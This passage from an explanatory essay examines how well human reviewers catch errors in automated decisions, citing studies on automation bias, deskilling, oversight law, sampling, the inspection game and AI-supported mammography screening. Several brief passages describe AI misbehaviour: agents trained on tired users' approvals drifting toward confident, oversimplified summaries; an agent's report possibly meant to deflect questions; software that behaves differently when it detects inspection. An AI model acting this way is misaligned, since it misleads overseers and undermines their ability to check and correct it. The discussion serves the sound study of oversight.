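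Former employees said the doctors did not open the patients' files. Cigna called that description incorrect and the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone treatment because they took place after patients had received care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

The cost of proper review helps to explain why Cigna wanted the system. Former executives said that a rejection could cost a few hundred dollars to process when a nurse and then a doctor examined the claim, so the company had found it cheaper to pay small claims without question. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a nerve damage test without review, and it considered adding the test to the program's list. It estimated that the program would reject 17,800 of these claims a year, without anyone reading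 them, and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per rejection. A proper review of each claim would probably have cost more than it saved.

Patients bore the cost of the program's mistakes. One man was billed $350 for a blood test his doctor had ordered. Cigna rejected his first appeal, and seven months after the test an outside reviewer found it justified. Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal this kind of rejection. When a patient gave up and paid a bill like this, the wrongful rejection cost him $350 and saved the same amount for the insurer or the employer funding his plan. The *L* in the formula can therefore be large for the person affected and zero or negative for the organisation that decides how much to spend on review.

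### Agency costs

Economists call this an agency problem. It arises whenever one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent (not necessarily a program), whose interests differ from its own. Jensen and Meckling applied the idea to companies in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). A manager who owns a small share of a company pays only that share of the cost of his lavish office, so he is likely to spend more on it than the other owners would like.

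TheoryHub, an online guide to academic theories, describes agency costs as the sum of three things. The principal spends money on monitoring, for example by auditing the manager's expenses. The agent spends money on bonding, which means giving the principal some assurance of good behaviour, for example by having an outsider check the accounts. The residual loss is the harm that the agent's different interests still cause after this spending.

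The same accounting is useful for a claims program, which has no interests of its own, though the company that sells it does. Without review, the small-claims office loses an average of £5.00 per decision to errors. With review, it spends £2.99 on monitoring, including the cost of the reviewer's wrong corrections, and loses £2.00 to the errors she misses, for a total of £4.99. Review therefore cuts the total cost by 0.2 percent, but a manager who looked only at the losses from missed errors would think it had cut the cost of errors by 60 percent.

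Bonding, in which the seller agrees to compensate the office for every error, may be better value because it gives the seller a strong reason to improve the program. Halving the error rate would save £2.50 per decision, or £2.5 million a day at the volume described above, whereas reviewing them all saves a penny per decision. But the office can recover only what the seller is able to pay, and somebody still has to find the errors before the office can claim for them. The compensation also would not help claimants if the office kept it.

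### Trust as a quantity

If trust means relying on something while checking it little, it should be possible to calculate how much someone trusts from how much she spends on checking. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?*, propose a way to do this. They start with what they call the stakes, the benefit that a person expects from relying on someone:

*S* = *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

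In this formula *p* is her estimate of the chance of success, *G* is what she gains from success and *L* is what she loses from failure. Monitoring costs *m* and makes success more likely, so the stakes depend on how much she plans to monitor. In the simplest version of the model, her level of trust is

*t* = 1 / (1 + *I*)

where *I* is the integral of 1/*S* over all levels of monitoring from zero to *m*. Trust equals 1 if she does not monitor at all and falls towards 0 as she monitors more. The same spending on monitoring reduces trust less when the stakes are high.

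In their example, a chief executive named Claire relies on her staff to complete a project. Success would bring in $150,000 and failure would cost $100,000. She thinks the staff have a 60 percent chance of succeeding without supervision, so the stakes start at $50,000. She plans to spend $65,000 on monitoring, which she expects to raise the chance to 86 percent and the stakes to $115,000. The model assumes that her confidence rises in a straight line with spending, so *I* is the natural logarithm of 115,000/50,000, or about 0.83. Her level of trust is 1/1.83, or about 0.55. She is very confident that the project will succeed, but much of that confidence comes from the monitoring.

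The model measures how much Claire trusts her staff, but it does not show whether she should monitor them. She spends $65,000 on monitoring to raise her expected benefit by $65,000, so on average she would do just as well without it. The measure of her trust also depends on a parameter for how quickly trust falls as monitoring increases. Loi and colleagues suggest estimating this parameter by asking her, and another permitted value would put her trust at 0.43.

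The measure also gives the maximum trust score, 1, to anyone who does not monitor but expects to benefit. If Claire thought the staff had only a 41 percent chance of success but had no money to supervise them, her trust would still be 1. Loi and colleagues accept that trust can be high because monitoring is impractical, even if the person trusting does not think the other party very trustworthy. On this measure, an office that stops reviewing a million decisions a day because it cannot afford the staff counts as trusting its system completely, although it has learned nothing new about the system.

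### The cost to the people under supervision

Claire's calculation assumes that more monitoring always makes success more likely. Loi and colleagues note that the same spending may achieve less where workers resent control and try to undermine it. This does not apply to a program, which makes the same errors whether or not anyone reviews its work. But many systems combine programs with people, and managers who tighten supervision usually apply it to both.

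In 2006 the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published an experiment on how people respond to control. They gave one player in each pair 120 points and had her choose how many to transfer to her partner, who received two points for each one she gave up. Before she chose, her partner could impose a minimum or leave her free to give any amount. Players transferred about 17.5 points on average when their partners imposed a minimum of 10, and about 23 when they didn't impose one. Most of those who responded badly to the minimum said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

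The effect may be smaller than this result suggests. In 2012 Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner reported four repetitions of the experiment. They also found that control discouraged some people, but usually not enough to make it backfire. A compulsory minimum in a laboratory game also differs from having a colleague read one's work, which people may welcome if the colleague is helpful.

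But even a small effect matters when a review barely pays for itself. Suppose people made the decisions in the small-claims office instead of a program, and constant review made them less careful, raising their error rate from 1 to 1.2 percent. The office would go from gaining a penny on each decision to losing 39 pence.

Supervision can also change the reasons people give or act on. Nguyen argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* that when experts have to justify themselves to outsiders, they may invent reasons outsiders will accept while still acting on their real ones. Or they may make only decisions that outsiders can understand, and so stop using some of the expertise others rely on them for. An experienced fraud investigator, for instance, may sense that something is wrong with a file before she can say what it is. If she has to give a reason that any auditor could follow, she may let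 the file through. Demanding reasons also exposes corruption and prejudice, so Nguyen does not conclude that organisations should stop. He thinks they have to accept some loss of expertise in exchange.

The loss can be severe when supervisors rely on a number that anyone can read. Every month, Cigna gave its medical directors a scorecard showing how quickly they had processed the claims its program rejected, so a doctor who opened every patient's file would have looked slow.

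## Why human reviewers miss errors

A Cigna doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could hardly have found a mistake in it. But reviewers with enough time miss errors too. Testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted in their Claude Code sessions, though they could have read each one in a few seconds. Researchers have studied several causes: errors may be too rare to hold a reviewer's attention, or the reviewer may defer to the machine, have lost the skill to judge its work, or have nothing to check its answer against.

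### Watching for something rare

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment prompted by radar operators who missed signals during long watches. His participants watched a pointer that moved round a blank dial one step each second. Twelve times in each half-hour it moved two steps at once, and they had to report each double step. They missed about 16 percent of them in the first half-hour and 26 percent in the second, and their performance changed little after that.

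Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, applied such findings to industrial plants that run automatically while a person watches for faults. She claims, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020), that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Mackworth's participants did better, still catching nearly three-quarters of the double steps in the second hour. Such a watcher is useful, but a plant should not depend on her alone to prevent an explosion.

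Even people who are not tired miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search pictures for tools hidden among other objects. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner. If reviewers of automated decisions do the same, they will catch a smaller share of a system's errors as the system improves. The small-claims office could not assume that a reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors when the system is wrong 5 percent of the time would still catch 60 percent when it is wrong 1 percent of the time.

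The most serious failures of AI agents may also be the hardest to notice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) lists 23 kinds of failure drawn from Reddit posts. The 73 experienced users surveyed for the paper rated the more severe failures as harder to notice. Users who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than those who had not. These ratings are users' opinions, not measurements of what they noticed, and users who had overlooked a failure would not have known they had experienced it.

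### Deferring to the machine

A reviewer shows automation bias when she accepts a machine's output instead of checking for herself. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested for this with a flight simulator. The study used 80 student volunteers, according to Aviation Today (2000). Half had only the instruments, while the other half also had a computer that monitored the instruments and told the students when to act. The students knew that the instruments were always right but that the computer could be wrong.

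The computer failed six times to report an event that the instruments showed. Students who had the computer responded to 59 percent of these events, compared with 97 percent for those who had only the instruments. The computer also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed them about two-thirds of the time. Psychologists call missing an unreported event an omission error and following such an instruction a commission error.

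*Automation*, a report on an experiment of the same design, found that an aid also modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. A machine that is usually right can therefore reduce the total number of errors while making its operator worse at catching the ones that remain.

Experts also defer to automated systems. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of doctors who use AI, describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories of suspicion after seeing suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

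| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures do not predict how often radiologists err at work, because nobody's treatment depended on the answers and real products are wrong far less often. But rarity is unlikely to explain the missed errors, since nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong.

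Reviewers can also miss an error because the software did not flag it. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study of ten readers in the British breast-screening service. On scans where the software had failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the software and 39 percent with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases.

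It is less clear that people defer more to machines than to other people. *Automation* concludes that omission errors arise from having an automated aid and not from general complacency, but it compared people who had an aid with people who had none, so it cannot show that a human adviser would have caused fewer of them. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same bad advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

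Reviewers can miss more errors after good experience with a system. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became less able to detect even obvious errors. A good record is a reason to check less, but the reviewer's job is to catch the errors a system makes despite its good record.

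Asking reviewers afterwards may not reliably show what they checked. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put professional pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" signs they would have expected to see but which had not been there.

### Losing the skill to judge

Bainbridge also argued that automation removes the practice people need to supervise it. In another passage from her paper, quoted on the flying blog Inner Airmanship (2018), she describes a designer who sees human operators as unreliable and tries to eliminate them. The designer's own mistakes can then become a major source of trouble, and the operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These are often the hardest, and the operators now have less practice than when they ran the whole process themselves.

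Pilots have supervised automated systems for decades. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft well, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display and working out which instrument had failed. Supervisors most need these skills of tracking and diagnosis, because they have to recognise that something is wrong before they can take over.

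The best-known evidence from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to highlight possible growths. It included only examinations done without the software. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the software was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software.

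In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations in the first phase and 27.2 percent in the last. The rate rose for three of them and fell for the other three.

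Both studies may be right, because Budzyń's team measured unassisted work when the doctors were using the software on other patients, while Pedersen's team measured it after the doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the effect may fade once the software is gone. Their results are hard to reconcile with a large permanent loss. Budzyń's team estimated that exposure to AI reduced the odds of finding an adenoma by 31 percent, and the Norwegian figures for experienced doctors are compatible with a reduction of at most 24 percent. This comparison is rough because the two teams counted different kinds of growth.

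Trainees face a different risk, which Hanhart and Zohar call never-skilling. A person who always works with a machine may never learn to work without it. In the Norwegian trial, the seven inexperienced doctors found growths in 31.9 percent of examinations before they had the software, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterwards. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients, the first and last figures were about the same. The trainees had gained well over a year of practice by then, so the software may have held back their learning, but the trial could not confirm this because it had no group of trainees who never used the software. In contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with such software later performed better, but their study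 included only six doctors.

### Nothing to check the answer against

A skilled and attentive reviewer can still miss errors if she has only the machine's answer to go on. Sarah Lebovitz studied three radiology departments, and only radiologists in the chest CT department had enough other images to question the tool's answers. Hanhart and Zohar report that Lebovitz found the outcome in the other two hard to distinguish from automation, although a radiologist signed every report.

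Even the radiologists who questioned the tool did so when it disagreed with them. Hanhart and Zohar point out that a doctor has no such prompt to question the tool when it agrees with her. If they both make the same mistake, she becomes more confident and doesn't check further.

A machine's explanation of its output is a poor substitute for independent evidence. Hanhart and Zohar cite a trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed written cases with the help of an AI model. A deliberately biased model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some doctors also saw images showing that irrelevant parts of an X-ray had influenced the model, but they did no better. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that a model could be biased in this way.

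In an example from Lumbroso's *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), an AI programming agent reports that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. The report could be an honest account or a way to avoid further questions. It becomes useful to a supervisor if the agent adds that the older version still referred to a part of the program that no longer exists, because she can look for that reference. Lumbroso cites experiments with language models in which explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency.

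The DWP official who reviews benefit advances reads the claimant's file without seeing the model's score, so she has evidence that is independent of the score. Someone who had only the score could agree or disagree with it but would have nothing to check it against.

### Whether a person improves on the machine

In experiments, a person and an AI system working together have done worse on average than the better of the two alone, though many organisations assume the pair will outperform both. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found a loss of 0.23 standard deviations, which is fairly small but statistically clear. The combination still usually beat the person alone.

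Across all the experiments, combining people with an AI helped when the people were better at the task and hurt when the AI was better. In one experiment, people recognised fake hotel reviews 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent. Together they managed 69 percent, so people overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In another, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. People who can do a task well also seem to know better when to ignore advice about it.

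The loss appeared in tasks that required a decision. There was an average gain in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, but only about a tenth of the results came from these tasks, and the gain could have been due to chance.

This finding weakens the case for per-decision review, because organisations tend to automate a decision once the machine does it better than their staff. The reviewer in the small-claims office likewise raises the number of errors in a thousand decisions from ten to about 24. But the meta-analysis mostly measured average accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. A reviewer who introduces several trivial errors but prevents one disaster lowers the average and may still be worth paying.

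The meta-analysis covers studies published up to June 2023, before most research on language models. Sánchez describes a trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues that fits its pattern. Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76 percent for those with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Hanhart and Zohar report a more favourable result from a 2026 trial by S. S. Everett and colleagues, in which doctors diagnosed written cases better with a language model than with conventional resources.

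In the largest recent trial, in Sweden, about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists or by radiologists supported by AI. According to Sánchez, radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent in the other group, without raising more false alarms, and the reading workload fell by 44 percent. This shows that radiologists do better with the software than without it, but no group had its scans read by the software alone, so the trial did not measure how much the radiologists added.

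Sánchez suggests a reason mammography has gone better than written diagnosis. Screening software marks a spot that the radiologist can inspect at once, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this directly, but it is consistent with what Lebovitz saw in the CT department.

### What the law asks of a reviewer

European law treats human involvement as a safeguard in two ways. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the exception is for a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their own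 view and contest the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations have an incentive to add a person who changes nothing. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this by requiring that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend, so having a bank clerk make the final decision does not necessarily take the process outside Article 22.

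Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret or override its output, and stop the system, and they must stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Two competent people must usually separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it.

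These duties do not apply yet. An amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. The 41 policies he examined restrict fully automated decisions, require that officials be able to overrule an algorithm, or require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and Green thinks the evidence shows that they mostly cannot. The rules therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output, and nobody has to ask whether the algorithm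 should be used at all. The agency can also easily blame that official if something goes wrong.

Discretion can add unfairness. Lumbroso describes research on Virginia, where judges receive a risk score for some offenders and may depart from the recommendation based on it. The research found that judges used this discretion differently for defendants of different races who had the same score. Nobody could see this in an individual case, because the law did not require judges to record their reasons in a form others could assess.

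Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. His general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong for tasks like mammography, where radiologists work well with software. But his remedy doesn't depend on that claim, because if review works in some settings and fails in others, an agency still needs evidence from its own setting.

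Article 14 partly addresses his point by naming automation bias as a danger and requiring *effective* oversight, which a regulator could interpret as a demand for evidence. But it does not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch, and awareness of automation bias offers limited protection. In a trial that Sánchez cites, erroneous advice from a language model worsened the reasoning of 44 doctors, even though all had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

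### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents gradually makes people less able to do it. An agent may take dozens of steps, call other programs and revise its plan along the way. Its user has to keep track of all this while pursuing her own goal and judging whether each request for approval is safe. She tires, approves more quickly and gets less practice at the work itself, so she is less able to judge the next request.

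They add that users' fatigue may change the agents too. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent has done well, and train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that write confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which users will find even easier to approve without thinking. This can happen without any developer intending it, because approval is then no longer a reliable sign of good work.

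Research on vigilance and automation bias supports the claim that reviewers approve carelessly. The claim that they lose skill has weaker support, including developers' accounts of their own boredom and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing with a model's help differs from overseeing a model, and the colonoscopy studies disagree about whether any loss of skill lasts. Mitchell and colleagues call the effect on training a potential feedback loop. They cite research showing that users prefer models that flatter them, which makes one link in the loop plausible but does not show that the whole loop operates.

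People may adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These differences make it harder to adapt, but people may still manage it. Experienced Claude Code users, for example, approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often, which may be a sensible way to save their attention.

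Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that a log is useful only to someone alert enough to read it and skilled enough to understand it. They want developers to design agents around overseers' limits, and employers to organise the work so that overseers stay capable of doing it. Their many remedies are proposals, and some are better supported than others.

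### How well the remedies work

One proposal is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. They then can't simply adopt its answer, and the organisation gets a record of how often the two independently agree. Hanhart and Zohar recommend this order especially for trainees.

Experiments suggest that having reviewers record their own answer before seeing the AI's makes them more independent but not necessarily more accurate. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. In the 2026 trial by S. S. Everett and colleagues, doctors were about equally accurate whether they saw the language model's assessment before or after making their own. Answering first therefore does little harm to accuracy, and it may preserve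 skills that a short trial cannot measure.

Making people think harder can also be unpopular. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a program made them decide before seeing its advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that chooses software by user satisfaction would probably reject those designs.

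Reviewers miss errors partly because errors are rare, and planting some makes them more common. Airports have long inserted images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage, partly to keep screeners alert and partly to test them. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. This supports planting errors as training, provided reviewers learn at once which ones they missed.

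Planted errors are also the simplest way to measure how many errors a reviewer catches, but a precise estimate requires many of them. Suppose the small-claims office plants 100 errors and its reviewer finds 60. Her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent. At 50 percent, each review loses the office 49 pence on average, and at 70 percent it gains 51 pence, so the test does not show whether her work is worth paying for. The planted errors must also be as hard to find as real ones, because cruder mistakes would lead the office to overestimate its reviewers.

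There is good evidence that rotation and breaks counter fatigue. Mackworth found that people kept up their performance when they worked in shorter spells with rests between them. But a rested reviewer can still defer to the machine, and rest does not change how rarely errors occur. Adding a second reviewer may not help. In a later flight study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews missed events and followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone. Those crews worked together, so separate checks, like those Article 14 requires for biometric matches, could still help.

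The same study found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, perhaps because people who have been warned can question an instruction they see but still don't know where to look when the system gives no prompt. The evidence for telling people they are accountable is weaker. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who *felt* accountable double-checked more and made fewer mistakes, but the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who were already careful may have been more likely to feel accountable.

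Mitchell and colleagues suggest countering the loss of skill by moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The doctors in Budzyń's Polish study were already doing something similar, examining some patients with the software and others without it, and their unassisted detection rate still fell. If the fall was real, occasional unassisted work was not enough to prevent it. The Norwegian results suggest that a longer period away from the software might be, but no trial has compared different amounts of practice.

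Practising unaided can also harm the people whose cases the reviewer handles. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found growths in about eight more patients per hundred with the software than before they had it. When doctors read stored images, the hospital can avoid this harm by running the software after the trainee has recorded her answer. In a live colonoscopy, she would have to examine the bowel a second time to do this.

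## Checking some decisions instead of all

Reviewing every decision costs the small-claims office £2 million a day in reviewers' time and leaves it barely better off. The office could review only some decisions instead, and the gain would depend on how it picks them.

### Random samples

Suppose that a system gets a proportion *q* of its decisions wrong and that a reviewer examines *k* of them, chosen at random. By the same reasoning as for a clean record, all of them are correct with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*. The chance that her sample contains at least one error is therefore

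1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If the system errs 1 percent of the time, a supervisor who checks 300 decisions has a 95 percent chance of seeing an error. If it errs once in 10,000 decisions, 1,000 checks give her only about a 9.5 percent chance, and by the rule of three she would need about 30,000 checks to reach 95 percent.

The number of checks needed does not depend on the total number of decisions, as long as the sample is a small part of the whole. An office that makes a million decisions a day and one that makes a hundred million both need about 30,000 checks, so the larger office does much less checking per decision. A clinic that makes 5,000 decisions a year would need six years to reach 30,000 checks, even if it checked every one.

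Samples are better for measuring common errors than for finding rare ones. At an error rate of 1 percent, a sample of 1,000 small claims contains about ten errors. If reviewers find ten, the true rate is probably between 0.5 and 1.8 percent. A sample of 10,000 would narrow the range to about 0.8 to 1.2 percent. But the system makes 10,000 errors a day, so correcting all ten errors in the smaller sample would help very few of the wronged claimants.

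These calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every error and never mistakes a correct decision for a wrong one. In a sample of 1,000, the office's reviewer would make about 26 changes, of which only six would be right. A manager who counted every change as a system error would put the system's error rate at 2.6 percent instead of 1 percent. He could correct for this if he knew how often she makes each kind of mistake. But if the system erred only once in 10,000 decisions, nearly all her changes would be wrong, and he could learn almost nothing about the system from them.

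If the office checks only a small sample, it can afford to review each sampled case properly. It could spend £30 on each of 1,000 decisions, enough for a second reviewer and a telephone call to the claimant, and this would cost only 1.5 percent as much as giving every decision a two-minute review.

A sample drawn from all decisions can still miss a fault that affects a small group. Suppose 1 percent of claimants belong to a group for which the system errs 20 percent of the time. A sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them and perhaps two of those errors, which could easily be attributed to chance. A separate sample of 300 from the group would contain about 60 errors and make the fault clear. But the office can draw that sample only if it suspects that the system is failing the group and records who belongs to it. DWP could not draw such samples for most of the characteristics that equality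 law protects, because it had enough data only on age.

### People who respond to inspection

When people make the decisions, inspection can also change how they behave. Game theorists study this with the inspection game, which Melvin Dresher analysed in the early 1960s for arms-control agreements.

Suppose a claims handler can gain *g* by approving a friend's false claim. If an inspector examines that claim, the handler gains nothing and pays a penalty *F*. An inspection costs *c* and, if the claim is false, prevents a loss of *L*, which is larger than *c*.

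Neither the inspector nor the handler can settle into a fixed habit. If the handler never cheated, the inspector would save money by not inspecting. The handler would then start to cheat, and the inspector would have reason to inspect again. The game's equilibrium is a pair of probabilities, one of inspecting and one of cheating, at which neither player can do better by changing their own.

If the inspector examines a claim with probability *p*, the handler who cheats expects to gain (1 − *p*)*g* and lose *pF*. He is indifferent between cheating and honesty when these are equal, which gives

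*p* = *g*/(*g* + *F*)

If the handler cheats with probability *v*, not inspecting costs the office *vL* on average, while inspecting costs *c*. The inspector is indifferent when

*v* = *c*/*L*

If a handler gains £100 by cheating undetected and loses £900 if caught, while an inspection costs the inspector £2 and undetected cheating costs the inspector £500, the inspector examines 10 percent of claims and the handler cheats on 0.4 percent of them. The violation rate can't fall to zero unless inspection is free, because an inspector who expects no violations has no reason to inspect.

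The penalty does not appear in the formula for *v*. If the office raised the penalty from £900 to £1,900, the inspector would examine 5 percent of claims instead of 10, and the handler would cheat as often as before. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about criminal punishment in 1989. The argument depends on inspectors checking less when penalties rise, but a police force with a fixed patrol schedule may not do so.

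An office can lower its total cost considerably by committing to an inspection rate in advance. In the equilibrium, inspections and undetected violations together cost £2 per claim, the same as inspecting every claim. If the office instead announces that it will inspect 11 percent of claims whatever happens, and the handler believes it, he stops cheating because it would lose him £10 on average. The office then spends only 22 pence per claim. The promise is hard to keep, because the inspectors will find nothing month after month and a manager looking for savings will be tempted to cut them. One way to protect them is to set up a separate inspectorate with its own budget.

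The inspection game does not apply to a program that merely makes mistakes, because the program gains nothing from an error and the threat of a penalty does not affect it. Checking a random tenth of its decisions catches at most about a tenth of its errors and prevents none of the others. The game still applies to people around the program, such as claimants who try to fool it or a seller who might skimp on testing. A program that can detect a test, like Volkswagen's engine software, is a harder case, because it can behave differently when inspected even though it does not respond to penalties.

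### Choosing the cases that need a person

Since checking a program doesn't deter errors, an office that wants to prevent them should have its reviewers check the decisions where errors are most likely or most harmful. Suppose a thousand small claims contain ten errors, and the 100 claims with the highest risk scores contain seven of them, leaving three in the other 900.

| Claims reviewed | Loss prevented | Cost of review and wrong changes | Net gain |
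|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 riskiest | £2,100 | £293 | £1,807 |
| The other 900 | £900 | £2,697 | −£1,797 |
| All 1,000 | £3,000 | £2,990 | £10 |

Reviewing everything breaks even only because the gain on the risky claims offsets the loss on the rest. If the office reviews only the risky ones, it needs a tenth of the staff and gains about £1.81 per decision instead of a penny. The reviewers also see an error in one in 14 files instead of one in 100, which may help them stay alert.

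A decision is worth reviewing if a mistake would be irreversible, even when a mistake is unlikely. Deleting a database that has no backup is irreversible, whereas an official can correct a wrong refusal on appeal. With this office's reviewers, a decision where a mistake could cost £50,000 is worth reviewing at an error rate of about one in 10,000. Uncertainty is another reason to have a person review a decision, though a program may report high confidence in cases it systematically gets wrong.

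#### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening provides the best evidence on selective checking. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial, whose detection rates Sánchez reports, used software to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe how it worked in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

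The researchers randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a program scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2 percent of the total. The program also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to read the mammogram before turning on the marks.

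The researchers then waited at least two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the count in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | Screening with AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
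| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29 percent more cancers while doing far fewer readings. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, but the number of low-grade early cancers, the type most likely to be harmless, did not rise.

The result for interval cancers is less decisive. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, so the trial met its target, but it did not show that selective reading prevents interval cancers.

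Removing a second reader cannot by itself reveal more cancers, so something else in the AI group must have helped. Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to make radiologists more alert when reading high-risk examinations and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. The marks may also have drawn radiologists' attention to spots they would have overlooked. Because the trial introduced the scores and marks at the same time as it reduced second readings, it cannot separate the effect of choosing which examinations get a second reader from the effect of helping radiologists read them.

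The radiologists still used their own judgment. The program labelled about 1 percent of examinations as extra-high risk. Their instructions were to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9 percent of them. Every mammogram also had at least one human reader. MASAI therefore supports dropping the second human check in most cases, which is much safer than dropping the only human check.

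#### What the selection leaves out

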